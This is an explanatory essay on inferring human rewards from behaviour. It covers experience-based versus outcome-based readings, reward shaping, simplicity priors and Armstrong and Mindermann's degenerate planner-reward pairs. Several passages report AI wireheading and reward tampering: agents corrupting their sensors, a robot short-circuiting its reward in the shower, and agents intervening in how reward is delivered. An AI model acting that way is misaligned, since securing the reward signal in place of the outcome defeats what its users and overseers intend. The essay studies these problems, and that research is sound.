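# Simplicity priors and the choice between experience-based and outcome-based readings of human rewards

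## What are the rival readings of human behaviour, and what is a simplicity prior?

Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, infers what people want from what they do. Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the largest real-world application they know of, engineers fitted a model to 110 million Google Maps trips, learned how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 per cent. A persistent difficulty is that different wants can produce identical behaviour. One obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits, but how much this helps depends on what the competing explanations disagree about. An especially awkward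 disagreement is whether a person wants the world to be a certain way or wants to experience it as being that way.

Suppose Ana waters her garden every day. She may want the garden to be alive, or she may want to look out of the window and see green. Wanting the garden alive is an outcome-based reward, which depends on how the world is, whether or not Ana ever perceives it. Wanting to see green is an experience-based reward, which depends only on what she senses or feels. On an ordinary day she gets both or neither, because a living garden looks green and a dead one looks brown. She could get one without the other only if someone replaced the window with a screen so convincing that she would never notice.

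A system that followed the outcome-based reading would keep the plants alive, even when Ana was away and could not see them. Under the experience-based reading, it could serve her just as well by installing the screen and letting the plants die.

### The two rewards written out

A state, s, is a full description of the world at one moment, here the condition of the garden and whether Ana faces a window or a screen. An observation, o, is what she perceives. A policy is a rule that determines what she does in each situation, and a reward is a function that assigns a number to how well things are going. Her planner is the procedure, including its errors and biases, that turns a reward into a policy. A world model describes how the world changes in response to actions and what observations it produces. It includes the observation map, O, which gives the observation for each state, so o = O(s).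 In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the decision-maker sees the state directly, but Ana's case requires a distinction between state and observation.

The outcome-based reward, R_out(s), is 1 when the garden is alive and 0 when it is dead. The experience-based reward, R_exp(o), is 1 when Ana sees green and 0 when she sees brown. Applying R_exp to the output of the observation map O gives R_exp(O(s)), which also depends on the state, so the two rewards can be compared directly.

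| Garden | Ana faces | She sees | R_out(s) | R_exp(O(s)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alive | window | green | 1 | 1 |
| dead | window | brown | 0 | 0 |
| alive | screen | green | 1 | 1 |
| dead | screen | green | 0 | 1 |

The rewards differ in only one of the four states, the dead garden behind a screen. If no screen exists, Ana can never reach that state. Each day of her life then earns as much under one reward as under the other, so any course of action has the same total under both. A planner that chooses by those totals will produce the same policy from either reward. This holds even if Ana plans badly, however short-sighted she is, as long as her planner uses nothing about the reward except the totals.

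Suppose that the effort of watering reduces her reward by 0.1 a day. Behind a window, watering yields 0.9 a day on both readings, and neglect yields 0 once the plants have died. Behind a free screen, watering still yields 0.9 on both readings. Neglect still yields 0 on the outcome-based reading but yields 1 on the experience-based one, so neglect becomes the best policy on the experience-based reading only.

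Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction for artificial agents. Their "utility agent" picks the action whose resulting state has the highest expected value, while their reinforcement learning agent picks the action with the highest expected received reward. They place a self-delusion function between the true reward signal and the received one. It changes nothing while the sensors work, but can return the maximum reward for any state once the agent has tampered with them. Wireheading means securing the signal this way while bypassing what it normally tracks. Ana's screen plays the same role for her eyesight, as does the picture in Everitt and Hutter's example of someone who checks the fridge for milk while holding a picture of milk before his eyes. They also connect the distinction to Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment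 about an experience machine that supplies perfect, pleasant delusions. The reinforcement learning agent would enter the machine, but the utility agent would not.

The ambiguity also arises when a machine interprets people's approval. A designer sends a large reward to signal that something in the world is satisfactory. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) points out that the agent may instead conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied the designer, and that "no observation can refute that".

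### Rescaling and shaping

Ambiguity is not new in this field. Rawat and Rust give a formula for the number of unknowns, which is 37 for the four states in the table and two actions, watering and resting. These unknowns cover the reward, Ana's beliefs about how states follow one another, and her discount factor (the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each day of delay). Her policy supplies only 4 numbers to determine them. Even when the observer knows her beliefs and discount factor, more than one reward fits her policy, though the ways those rewards can differ are well understood.

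Part of the ambiguity is the scale of the rewards. In the standard model, people choose noisily. They take an action more often the better it looks in the long run, and a "temperature" sets how noisy they are. If all of Ana's rewards and her temperature doubled, she would behave exactly as before. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) follows the usual practice of setting the temperature to 1 and measuring reward in the resulting units. The lost scale would matter to someone weighing Ana's wants against her neighbour's, but not to someone serving Ana alone.

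The rest is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s with

r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β · E[Φ(s′)],

where β is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and E is the average over what that state might be. Let Φ be 5 when the garden is alive and 0 when it is dead, let β be 0.9, and leave the effort of watering aside. A day on which the garden is alive and will survive the night now earns 1 + 5 − 4.5 = 1.5. A day on which it is alive and about to die earns 6. Read naively, the new reward suggests that Ana enjoys killing plants. But a garden that dies tomorrow yields 6 in total and one that lives for ever yields 15, a gap of 9. Under the original reward the totals were 1 and 10, also a gap of 9. Shaping has added 5 to everything and moved no comparison.

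Kang (2026) gives a short general proof in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. Shaping adds Φ(s) to the long-run value of every action available in s, and choice probabilities depend only on the differences between these values, so shaping leaves the probabilities unchanged. Conversely, if the transition probabilities and the discount factor are fixed, two rewards that lead to the same complete policy differ only by a shaping term.

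The family of shaped rewards includes the logarithm of the policy itself, which anyone can read off Ana's behaviour and which fits that behaviour perfectly. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that this reward gives the right difference in value between any two policies, so an adviser could rank plans for Ana without learning her true reward. This result holds only for the transition probabilities and discount factor under which she was observed. Rawat and Rust warn that rewards which agree in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. Econometricians often choose among the shaped rewards by convention, fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. Kang notes that in a classic study of bus maintenance, this action is replacing the engine. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that observing the same agent in two environments with sufficiently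 different transitions determines the reward up to a constant.

Ana's two rewards escape all of this because they differ only in a part of the world that she never visits. Kang's converse compares complete policies, including what Ana would do in front of a screen, but an observer sees only what she does in the situations she actually meets. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) state in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the distribution of observed behaviour identifies a reward only up to potential shaping plus arbitrary changes on events of probability zero. While screens do not exist, a dead garden behind a screen is such an event. Waiting for Ana to make a mistake does not help, because every available action already has some chance of being taken in the noisy-choice model, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that all the resulting policies assign probability zero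 to the same events.

The ambiguity between R_out and R_exp is worse than the ambiguity from shaping. If the world model includes the screen from the start, shaping the reward leaves the recommended policy unchanged everywhere, including at the screen. But replacing R_out with R_exp reverses the recommendation at the screen, where a system serving Ana has to make a decision. An anchor convention cannot resolve this ambiguity, because assigning a value to the disputed state would assume the answer. A second environment helps only if it contains something like the screen, so adding more gardens with ordinary windows would not help.

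*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives a closely parallel example in which the hidden difference is in an agent's beliefs. A medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned their effects correctly. It might hold either of two causal models, both of which reproduce every observed frequency exactly. Then the patients start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure. The odds for the two treatments are now 0.8 and 0.2 under one model but 0.4 and 0.8 under the other, so the best choice depends on which model the AI holds. Someone with only the earlier records can't tell which treatment it will choose.

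Someone could offer Ana a screen and see what she does. Refusing it would favour the outcome-based reading, but only if her refusal was not a planning mistake, and theorems show that simplicity cannot separate a person's mistakes from her values.

### Description length and the simplicity prior

When observations fit several hypotheses equally well, the usual way to choose between them is to prefer the simplest. The standard precise measure of simplicity is description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs an object in some fixed programming language. A million zeros have a very short description, because a short program can print 0 a million times, whereas a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. No general procedure computes description lengths. Finding a program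 that outputs an object gives only an upper bound on its description length, since someone may later find a shorter program.

A simplicity prior gives a hypothesis of length L a starting weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves it. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that the experience-based reward takes 490 bits and the outcome-based reward takes 500. The gap of 10 bits gives odds of 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of the experience-based reading. If these are the only candidates, its probability is 99.9 per cent. (Which reward is really shorter, and by how much, depends on whether the count includes the world model and the observation map.)

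Evidence normally corrects a prior. By Bayes' rule, each new observation multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses. An observation twice as likely on the outcome-based reading would cancel one bit of the gap, and ten such independent observations would cancel all of it. But both readings predict Ana's watering equally well, so observing it doesn't change the odds. After ten years of watering, they are still the 1,024 to 1 set by the prior.

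The choice of programming language therefore matters a great deal. Any general-purpose language can run an interpreter for any other, so changing the language lengthens a description by at most the size of the interpreter, a constant that does not depend on the object. This constant, which theorists often treat as a technicality, can easily run to thousands of bits, and the difference between two objects' description lengths can shift by up to twice as much. By comparison, ten bits is little more than one character of ordinary text.

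We can even design a language to favour a chosen reward. Suppose the one-bit program "0" outputs the outcome-based reward, and "1" followed by any program runs that program in the old language. The new language can still express everything the old one could, but the outcome-based reward now takes 1 bit and the experience-based reward takes 491. The odds change from 1,024 to 1 in favour of the experience-based reward to 2^490 to 1 in favour of the outcome-based reward.

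Excluding this language as contrived and allowing only natural ones would not settle which reading is simpler, because each reading has natural languages that favour it. A language with a short built-in term for a green patch in the visual field favours the experience-based reward, and one with a short built-in term for a living plant favours the outcome-based reward. When hypotheses predict different data, enough data leads to the same conclusion in all reasonable languages, because the constant stays fixed while evidence accumulates. But as long as Ana has only a window to look through, the two readings predict the same data, so no amount of it outweighs the constant.

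## Why can simplicity not separate values from planning errors?

Suppose Ana turns down the screen. She may want a living garden and have noticed that a screen would not give her one. Or she may only want to see green and have refused by mistake, because she distrusts salesmen. These accounts give her different rewards and different planners, but both predict the refusal. Anyone who infers wants from behaviour therefore has to infer the reward and the planner together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether preferring the simplest combination would find the right one. They proved that some absurd combinations are always about as simple as the simplest one, and they conjectured that the combination people would endorse is more complex.

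They call a planner p and a reward R compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner produces exactly that policy when given that reward. They also assume the observer knows the entire policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. This difficulty is therefore separate from the one about states she never visits, and watching her in front of a screen would not remove it.

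We can check each step with a smaller garden, which is either dry or wet. Each day Ana either waters it or rests. The garden is wet the day after she waters and dry the day after she rests, regardless of its state before. Her policy π is to water when the garden is dry and rest when it is wet, so she waters every second day.

Suppose her friends say she does this because she wants the garden wet but forgets that it dries out overnight. Their reward, R*, is 1 for each wet day, minus 0.1 for the effort of each watering. Their planner, p*, is sensible except for its false assumption that a wet garden stays wet. Given R*, p* leads to watering when the garden is dry, because under that assumption one watering keeps it wet for good, and to resting when it is wet, because another watering would waste 0.1. So (p*, R*) is compatible with π, and it implies that Ana is making a mistake, since she averages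 a reward of 0.45 a day and could average 0.9 by watering daily. A system that accepted her friends' account would remind her to water on the days when she rests.

### Any reward fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann show that for every policy π and every reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The one-line proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. For example, a stranger might insist that Ana wants the garden dry. Pairing that reward with a planner that always returns "water when dry, rest when wet" still predicts everything she does.

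That planner is absurd as a model of human psychology, but the problem the theorem identifies does not depend on it. Two states and two actions allow four policies. A planner assigns one of the four to each reward, so n candidate rewards give 4^n planners, and for any particular reward exactly a quarter of them return π. An observer who considered all planners equally likely would give Ana's policy a probability of 1/4 under every reward. By Bayes' rule, watching her would not change the odds between rewards.

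In general, the probability of a policy given a reward is an average over planners, weighted by each planner's probability. It cannot be calculated until someone supplies those weights. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

Even a full view of the machinery need not help. Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button, and changes back at the next press of the switch. That is its complete algorithm. It might want the first button pressed, in which case the switch acts like coercive brain surgery. It might want the second button pressed, in which case the switch frees it from an annoying social obligation. Or the switch might change which button it enjoys.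 (In the paper's own example, a poker player's algorithm does reveal whether she is playing for money or for love, but only if the names of its variables mean what they appear to mean.)

### No policy can promise less than half the maximal regret

A system that cannot identify the reward might still try to hedge by limiting its regret, which is the reward lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a limit on how well an agent can hedge when its reward signal may be false in any state. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this result to human behaviour by treating it as a corrupted version of the best behaviour.

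Suppose the system controls the hose for ten days, and effort doesn't affect the reward. One candidate reward gives 1 point for each wet day, and its mirror image gives 1 point for each dry day. A policy that produces k wet days gets k points under the first reward and 10 − k under the second. The best policy for each reward gets 10, so the system's regrets are 10 − k and k. These add up to 10, so at least one of them must be 5 or more. Every policy therefore risks at least half the maximum regret of 10, which would result, for instance, from watering daily for someone who wants the garden dry.

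The general proof has the same shape. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the mirror image of R is 1 − R. Take the reward R for which the best and worst policies differ most over t days, and let them earn M and m. A policy that earns G under R earns t − G under the mirror image, where the best possible total is t − m. Its regret is M − G under R and

(t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

under the mirror image. These add up to M − m, the largest regret possible, so one of them is at least half of it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a two-state example in which no policy does better than alternating between the states, which happens to be Ana's routine. Alternating loses half of the attainable value whichever state the true reward favours.

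Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a household robot that gets the maximum reward when it stands in the shower, because doing so short-circuits its sensor. The robot can't tell whether the shower reward or the reward for baking cakes is false, so it could be making a mistake whether it stays in the shower or leaves to bake.

Both papers concede that such a result is unsurprising, because it allows every reward, however bizarre. The bound also covers only the worst case. Someone who gave the dry-garden reward a one-in-a-million chance would rightly water daily. But that person would need a reason for those odds, and simplicity is the obvious candidate.

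### What simplicity usually buys

Theorems like these, called no-free-lunch results, show that no method of inference does well without assumptions beyond the data. In ordinary prediction, a preference for simplicity is often enough. Suppose Ana has watered on all hundred dry days so far, and the task is to predict whether she will water on the next one. If all possible sequences of choices were equally likely, the odds would be even despite her record. A simplicity prior favors watering, because "water whenever it is dry" has a shorter program than "water on the first hundred dry days, then rest". *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that if a prior of this kind generates the problems, there is a free lunch, though possibly a small one. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) likewise concludes from work on universal learners that preferring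 simple answers is enough for learning from simple data.

Finding Ana's policy brings an observer no closer to her reward, because every compatible pair of planner and reward predicts the same waterings. Armstrong recalls that he initially expected description length to distinguish between the pairs. He found instead that the information in a policy can sit entirely in the planner or entirely in the reward, and that moving it from one to the other doesn't seem to lengthen the pair's description.

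### Three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann build three compatible pairs mechanically from the policy. They call such pairs degenerate because the pairs reproduce the behaviour but don't plausibly describe what the person wants.

The indifferent pair has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that returns π whatever the reward. Ana would then want nothing and water out of habit. The greedy pair has a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward, R_π, that is 1 for the action π prescribes and 0 for any other. Ana would then want only to do what she already does. The anti-greedy pair negates both parts, so its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward and its reward is −R_π. Ana would then always do what she dislikes.

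| Pair | Dry, water | Dry, rest | Wet, water | Wet, rest | Planner's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | return π regardless |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | take the highest number |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | take the lowest number |

Each row yields π. When the garden is dry, the reward is 1 for watering and 0 for resting, so the greedy planner waters. When the garden is wet, the rewards are swapped, so the planner rests. The anti-greedy planner makes the same choices because its rewards are −1 and 0, and it picks the lower one.

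A system would treat Ana very differently depending on which of these rewards it adopted. With the zero reward, it would have no reason to prefer one garden to another. With R_π, it would hold her to watering every second day and count any improvement in her routine as a loss. With −R_π, it would stop her from watering a dry garden, so the garden would stay dry permanently.

### Why the degenerate pairs are short

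Adding the instruction "now run the planner on the reward" to any program that outputs a compatible pair gives a program that outputs π. So no compatible pair can be shorter than π by more than the length of that instruction. Adding "ignore the input and do this" and a zero reward to the shortest program for π gives a program for the indifferent pair. So the indifferent pair is longer than π by at most the length of that addition.

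Suppose, for the arithmetic, that the shortest program for a real person's policy takes 1,000,000 bits, the instruction 50 and the wrapper 100. Every compatible pair then takes at least 999,950 bits, and the indifferent pair takes at most 1,000,100. It is within 150 bits of the shortest compatible pair, whatever that pair may be. The greedy pair needs a different wrapper, which consists of a line that returns 1 if an action matches π and 0 otherwise and a loop that finds the largest value. The anti-greedy pair needs two minus signs as well. (In the two-state garden these comparisons mean little, because two bits are enough to pick out one of four policies and the wrappers would be far longer than the policy. They matter when the policy is enormous.)

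This assumes a programming language in which the additions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude contrived languages by defining what makes a language reasonable. They combine six basic operations, such as running a planner on a reward or turning a policy into R_π, into four conversions. Three of the conversions each turn any compatible pair into a different degenerate pair, and the fourth negates both the planner and the reward. A language is c-reasonable if no conversion lengthens a pair by more than c bits. All three degenerate pairs are then within c bits of the shortest compatible pair.

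Stated like this, the proposition is almost true by definition, and the important question is whether ordinary languages are c-reasonable for a small c. This is easy to believe, because in most standard languages finding the best action takes a loop, a comparison and a stored value, and the other operations are no harder. How small c must be is a matter of intuition, and what makes a language reasonable in general is a long-standing open problem.

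### Negating the planner and the reward

The planner p and reward R that people would endorse can also both be negated without changing the policy. The planner −p responds to any reward as p would respond to the negative of that reward, so (−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

In the garden, −R* gives Ana a reward of −1 for each wet day and 0.1 for watering. Under the planner −p*, she picks the action she believes will earn the least reward. When the garden is dry, she waters it because she believes this will keep it wet for ever. When it is wet, she rests because watering would earn her 0.1. These choices match Ana's policy. On this reading, she wants a dry garden but consistently acts against that goal, and a system that maximised −R* would never let anyone water. The two pairs differ by two minus signs, so in a c-reasonable language their lengths differ by at most c.

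Simplicity priors penalise unnecessary negations, but whether the original pair or the negated pair contains one depends on convention. Many engineers write programs that minimise a loss instead of maximising a reward, and such a program, read as a planner and a reward, already has the negated form. If the shortest description of Ana were in terms of losses, the prior would favour the negated pair, and a system that maximised its "reward" would work against her.

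### Charging for running time

Description length does not include a program's running time, and the greedy pair wastes time. To choose among 1,000 actions, its planner evaluates R_π 1,000 times, and each evaluation runs the whole of π. A measure that included running time might penalize this waste. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures. Kt adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, and KT adds the running time itself. If π takes a million steps, the extra evaluations add only about ten to Kt but almost a billion to KT.

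Neither measure puts the indifferent pair at a disadvantage, because its planner ignores the reward and so takes about as long to run as π does. For the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann must also assume that a planner can read the reward's source code. It can then recognise code of the form "1 if π would do this, otherwise 0", run π once and return the answer. They only sketch this proof, but the indifferent pair alone shows that penalising running time does not eliminate the degenerate pairs.

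Limiting the complexity of only one part of the pair also fails. A limit on the reward admits the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and a limit on the planner admits the greedy pair. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs but admit mixtures of them. For example, a planner could water a dry garden whatever the reward is and act greedily when the garden is wet, with a reward of 1 for resting when the garden is wet and 0 for everything else. This pair is compatible with π. With more states, one could divide the information between planner and reward in any proportion.

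Machine-learning engineers rarely compute anything like description length. Instead, they use regularisation, a family of practical penalties on complicated models. Rohin Shah writes in a note on Armstrong's post that the proof does not clearly extend to every such penalty, though he finds the proof suggestive.

### The conjecture about the endorsed pair

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that simplicity cannot rank the degenerate pairs far below the others. They also conjecture that it ranks the degenerate pairs above the pair people would endorse, meaning one that agrees with human judgements of rationality. Anyone who could define that agreement formally would probably have solved the problem already.

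One reason they give is that an endorsed pair has to contain a lot of detail. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. An endorsed pair would have to specify how strong this effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and which people are most susceptible. It would have to do the same for every other bias, because anyone who has the pair can calculate the person's regret in every situation. That calculation is trivial for the degenerate pairs, since regret is zero everywhere for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and the anti-greedy pair loses exactly 1 at every step.

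They also argue that these judgements depend on who makes them. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard axiom of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of the questions can also change what people report about their own values. So a particular division of Ana's behaviour into wants and mistakes seems to contain information about the person who made the division, and that information is not in her policy.

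Armstrong and Mindermann's last reason is that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for deriving wants from behaviour. Economists' theory of revealed preference is the most explicit attempt, but it assumes that people choose rationally. They call this record indicative and do not claim it as proof.

*Preferences and biases, the information argument* reduces the case to the claim that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour. A commenter doubted this because behaviour also contains a great deal of information, much of it irrelevant to what anyone wants. The reply was that behaviour can be completely explained by saying that "humans are always fully rational" and always do what they want, and that this explanation is strictly simpler than any that includes biases.

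### Could the endorsed pair be the shortest after all?

That reply assumes what is in dispute. A human policy is very complicated, and its shortest program might work by running the endorsed planner on the endorsed reward. The degenerate pairs are built from the policy's shortest program, so each would then contain the endorsed pair plus some extra code. The endorsed pair would be the shortest, and all the theorems would still hold.

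The complexity of human bias is not evidence against this possibility, because a complicated policy may need a complicated program. Nor is the mere fact that the endorsed pair contains more information than the policy. Every program that generates a policy contains information that the policy lacks, such as the order of the program's steps, yet the length of the shortest such program is, by definition, the policy's description length.

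A sharper version of the information argument uses B, the complete list of Ana's mistakes and how much worse off each one leaves her. The endorsed pair determines both π and B, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that outputs the two together. By a standard theorem, the length of that program is the description length of π plus the number of bits needed to obtain B from the shortest program for π, up to a small correction. Similarly, if one compressed file unpacks into a photograph and another unpacks into the same photograph plus a large unrelated one, the second file has to be bigger. But if the extra photograph is a mirror image of the first, the second file can be almost the same size. The conjecture can therefore fail only if some short rule extracts Ana's mistakes from her policy.

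Such a rule might exist. The policy covers what Ana would say if someone asked about her mistakes, so "ask her, in these words" is a short rule. Her answers would vary with the wording, and people are partly blind to their own biases, so few would endorse the resulting list without corrections, though these might be brief. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* itself suggests that an AI with a good grasp of human concepts might need little more than an instruction to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true.

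Even here, a modest difference in length produces extreme odds under a simplicity prior. If the rule takes 300 bits and the wrapper for the indifferent pair takes 100, the prior favors the indifferent pair by 200 bits, or odds of 2^200 to 1. The endorsed pair avoids this penalty only if the shortest program for the policy already contains it and no extra bits are needed to identify which parts are the wants. That seems unlikely, because such a program would probably describe something like a brain and its history, and nothing guarantees that it would divide neatly into a planner and a reward. If it did, the endorsed pair would be at most c bits shorter than the degenerate pairs. Changing the programming language can shift lengths by more than that, so another reasonable language might reverse the order.

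The conjecture remains unproved but is more likely true than false. Its best support is the sharper information argument, combined with the evidence that people disagree about which behaviour is a mistake.

### The comparison with physics

The argument may also prove too much. Suppose we replace the policy with the whole history of the universe, the planner with the laws of nature, and the reward with the initial conditions. There are degenerate pairs here too: the initial conditions could be empty while the laws specify everything that happens, or the initial conditions could contain the entire history while the laws do nothing. By the same reasoning, both pairs are within a constant of the shortest pair. Yet physicists regularly rely on simplicity, and few philosophers of science think they should stop.

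Physicists want predictions, and a degenerate pair that outputs the right history provides them. People who want to help Ana do better than she does by herself need to know her reward separately from how she plans. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar distinction in machine learning. Preferences inferred to imitate someone need only be useful for that, while understanding the person's motives requires the true ones. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* contrasts the way we attribute preferences to people with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we attribute beliefs and desires to something in order to predict it. We also attribute preferences to people to find out what would satisfy them.

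This answer is incomplete, because physicists also ask what would have happened if things had been different. For example, if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet, would anyone have launched a missile? If the initial conditions are empty and the laws just list the actual history, changing the conditions changes nothing, so posting the codes would have been harmless. To get a sensible answer, physicists need the right division into laws and conditions, just as Ana's helpers need the right division into planner and reward.

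We can accept the parallel up to a point. Using description length alone on one complete history probably would not reveal laws that hold reliably in other histories. But physicists have more evidence. The same laws take each moment to the next, so even one history contains countless examples of them acting on different inputs. Experimenters can also set up new conditions and observe the results. By contrast, a planner turns a whole reward function into a whole policy, and an observer of Ana sees only one policy, produced from one reward function that nobody has observed. Nobody can replace her reward function to see what policy her planner would then produce.

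The parallel with physics fails completely once every "what if" question has an answer. If physicists knew what the world would do from every possible starting point, they would have little left to learn about its laws. Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer the equivalent knowledge of Ana, a policy that covers every situation, but her reward is still undetermined. So the objection does not refute their argument, although it does show that simplicity alone is not enough in physics either.

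### Ruling out the degenerate pairs by hand

People agree about many of one another's wants and mistakes. If simplicity cannot explain this, they must share assumptions about what counts as a value or an error. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and observation cannot supply them. Ana's testimony cannot supply them either. If she says that she forgets how quickly the garden dries, saying so is one more action in her policy, and every compatible pair predicts it, including the one on which she wants nothing and talks by rote. To treat her words as evidence about her wants, we have to assume that she is sincere and knows herself.

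An added assumption could easily exclude the three degenerate pairs. Armstrong agrees that rejecting any specific reward takes at most one bit, but he replies that a vast number of others remain, many of them simpler than the endorsed one. One reader of his post suggested requiring a person's policy to be much better than random at earning the reward. In the small garden, Ana's mistake loses so much reward that she averages 0.45 under R*, exactly what someone would average by tossing a coin each day to decide whether to water. The requirement would therefore wrongly exclude her friends' account and keep the greedy pair, under which she is perfect.

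Stronger assumptions about the planner can sometimes make it possible to infer a person's reward. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) assume that the person is still learning to act well. In one version her average regret shrinks towards zero over time, and in another her choices settle into the noisy but sensible pattern of the standard model. The researchers prove guarantees for several methods of inferring her reward under these assumptions, and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

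Suppose everyone accepts p*, the planner that forgets about drying. Fixing the planner rules out the degenerate pairs, but at an ordinary window p* still produces the same policy from both of Ana's original rewards. The two rewards can then be compared on length alone, and none of these theorems determines which is shorter.

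## Is it simpler to suppose that people want only experiences?

An old argument in philosophy suggests that the experience-based reward is the shorter of the two. It comes from psychological hedonism, the view that people ultimately want only pleasure and the avoidance of pain. Jeremy Bentham wrote in the 1780s that nature had placed mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure". A hedonist can agree that Ana wants her garden alive, but thinks she wants this only as a means to pleasure or to avoiding pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* defines a desire as instrumental if a person has it because she thinks satisfying it will lead to something else she wants, and as ultimate if she wants its object for its own sake.

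Almost everyone accepts that people want pleasure for its own sake. Hedonists explain all behaviour with that one kind of ultimate desire, while pluralists add others, such as a desire for a child's welfare. If both accounts fit the same behaviour, simplicity seems to favour hedonism, because the extra desires are not needed to explain it.

Hedonism is a special case of the experience-based reading. R_exp rewards Ana for seeing green, while a hedonist's reward would count the pleasure that seeing green gives her. Egoism, the wider view that all ultimate desires are self-interested, need not be experience-based. Someone who wants to be famous after his death is self-interested, but he will never experience what he wants. Bishop Joseph Butler pointed out in 1726 that a vengeful person may simply want someone else to suffer. This too is a desire about the world, and it is neither selfish nor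 kind.

### One desire and many beliefs

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson answered the simplicity argument in *Unto Others* (1998) by arguing that hedonism assumes fewer ultimate desires but more beliefs. If Ana ultimately wants only pleasure, she will water the garden only if she believes that watering leads to pleasure, and she needs a similar belief for each other thing she looks after. If she wants the garden alive for its own sake, she needs none of these beliefs.

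Suppose, as a rough illustration, that Ana cares about twenty things besides pleasure, and that it takes 50 bits to name each of them and 30 to name pleasure. A hedonist can then describe her reward in 30 bits, while a pluralist needs 1,030. But the hedonist still has to explain why Ana waters her own plants and not her neighbour's, so the twenty things reappear in her beliefs about what leads to pleasure. If encoding "leads to pleasure" takes 5 more bits per belief, the hedonist's total is 30 + 20 × 55 = 1,130 bits, which is 100 more than the pluralist's.

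Writing "leads to pleasure" only once, at the head of the list, cuts the hedonist description to 1,035 bits. Also, even if Ana is a pluralist, she presumably knows that her garden pleases her. If her behaviour shows that she knows this, the pluralist description must include the same beliefs, plus a line saying that she also wants everything on the list for its own sake. If that line takes 10 bits, the pluralist description is 1,045 bits long, 10 more than the hedonist one.

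So each account contains the list of things Ana cares about once. The remaining difference is a few bits, and using a different programming language could reverse it. The hedonist account looked 1,000 bits shorter only because the first count left out her beliefs.

Sober and Wilson also had an evolutionary argument that does not depend on counting bits. Natural selection favored parents who reliably look after their children. These parents could have had an ultimate desire for their children's welfare, or a desire for pleasure plus some link between pleasure and their children's welfare. *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (Stich, 2006) works out these designs step by step. The altruistic parent sees that the child needs help, decides what would help most and does it. A hedonistic parent does the same, but only because she believes she will feel bad later if she does not help.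 In a more complicated version, the child's need makes her feel bad now, and she has to notice this feeling, know its cause and believe that helping will end it.

According to Sober and Wilson, these extra steps can fail. The pain might not follow every time, or it might be too weak to compete with the pleasure of eating ice cream. A parent who helps and feels no better might also learn to stop helping.

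Stich finds the first two worries unconvincing. Natural selection produced fear, which also depends on a link between beliefs and feelings and has to be much stronger at the sight of a tiger than at the thought of a stubbed toe. Stich also credits the philosopher Edouard Machery with the point that the strength of altruists' desires needs tuning, because their desire to help the child has to outweigh their other ultimate desires.

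He takes the third worry more seriously, but thinks the link to pleasure might not be an ordinary belief. People keep following grammatical rules when they speak, even if they hold mistaken theories about those rules. If "helping will end my distress" is fixed in the mind in a similar way, the hedonistic parent will keep believing it even when helping doesn't end the distress, and will be as dependable as the altruistic parent.

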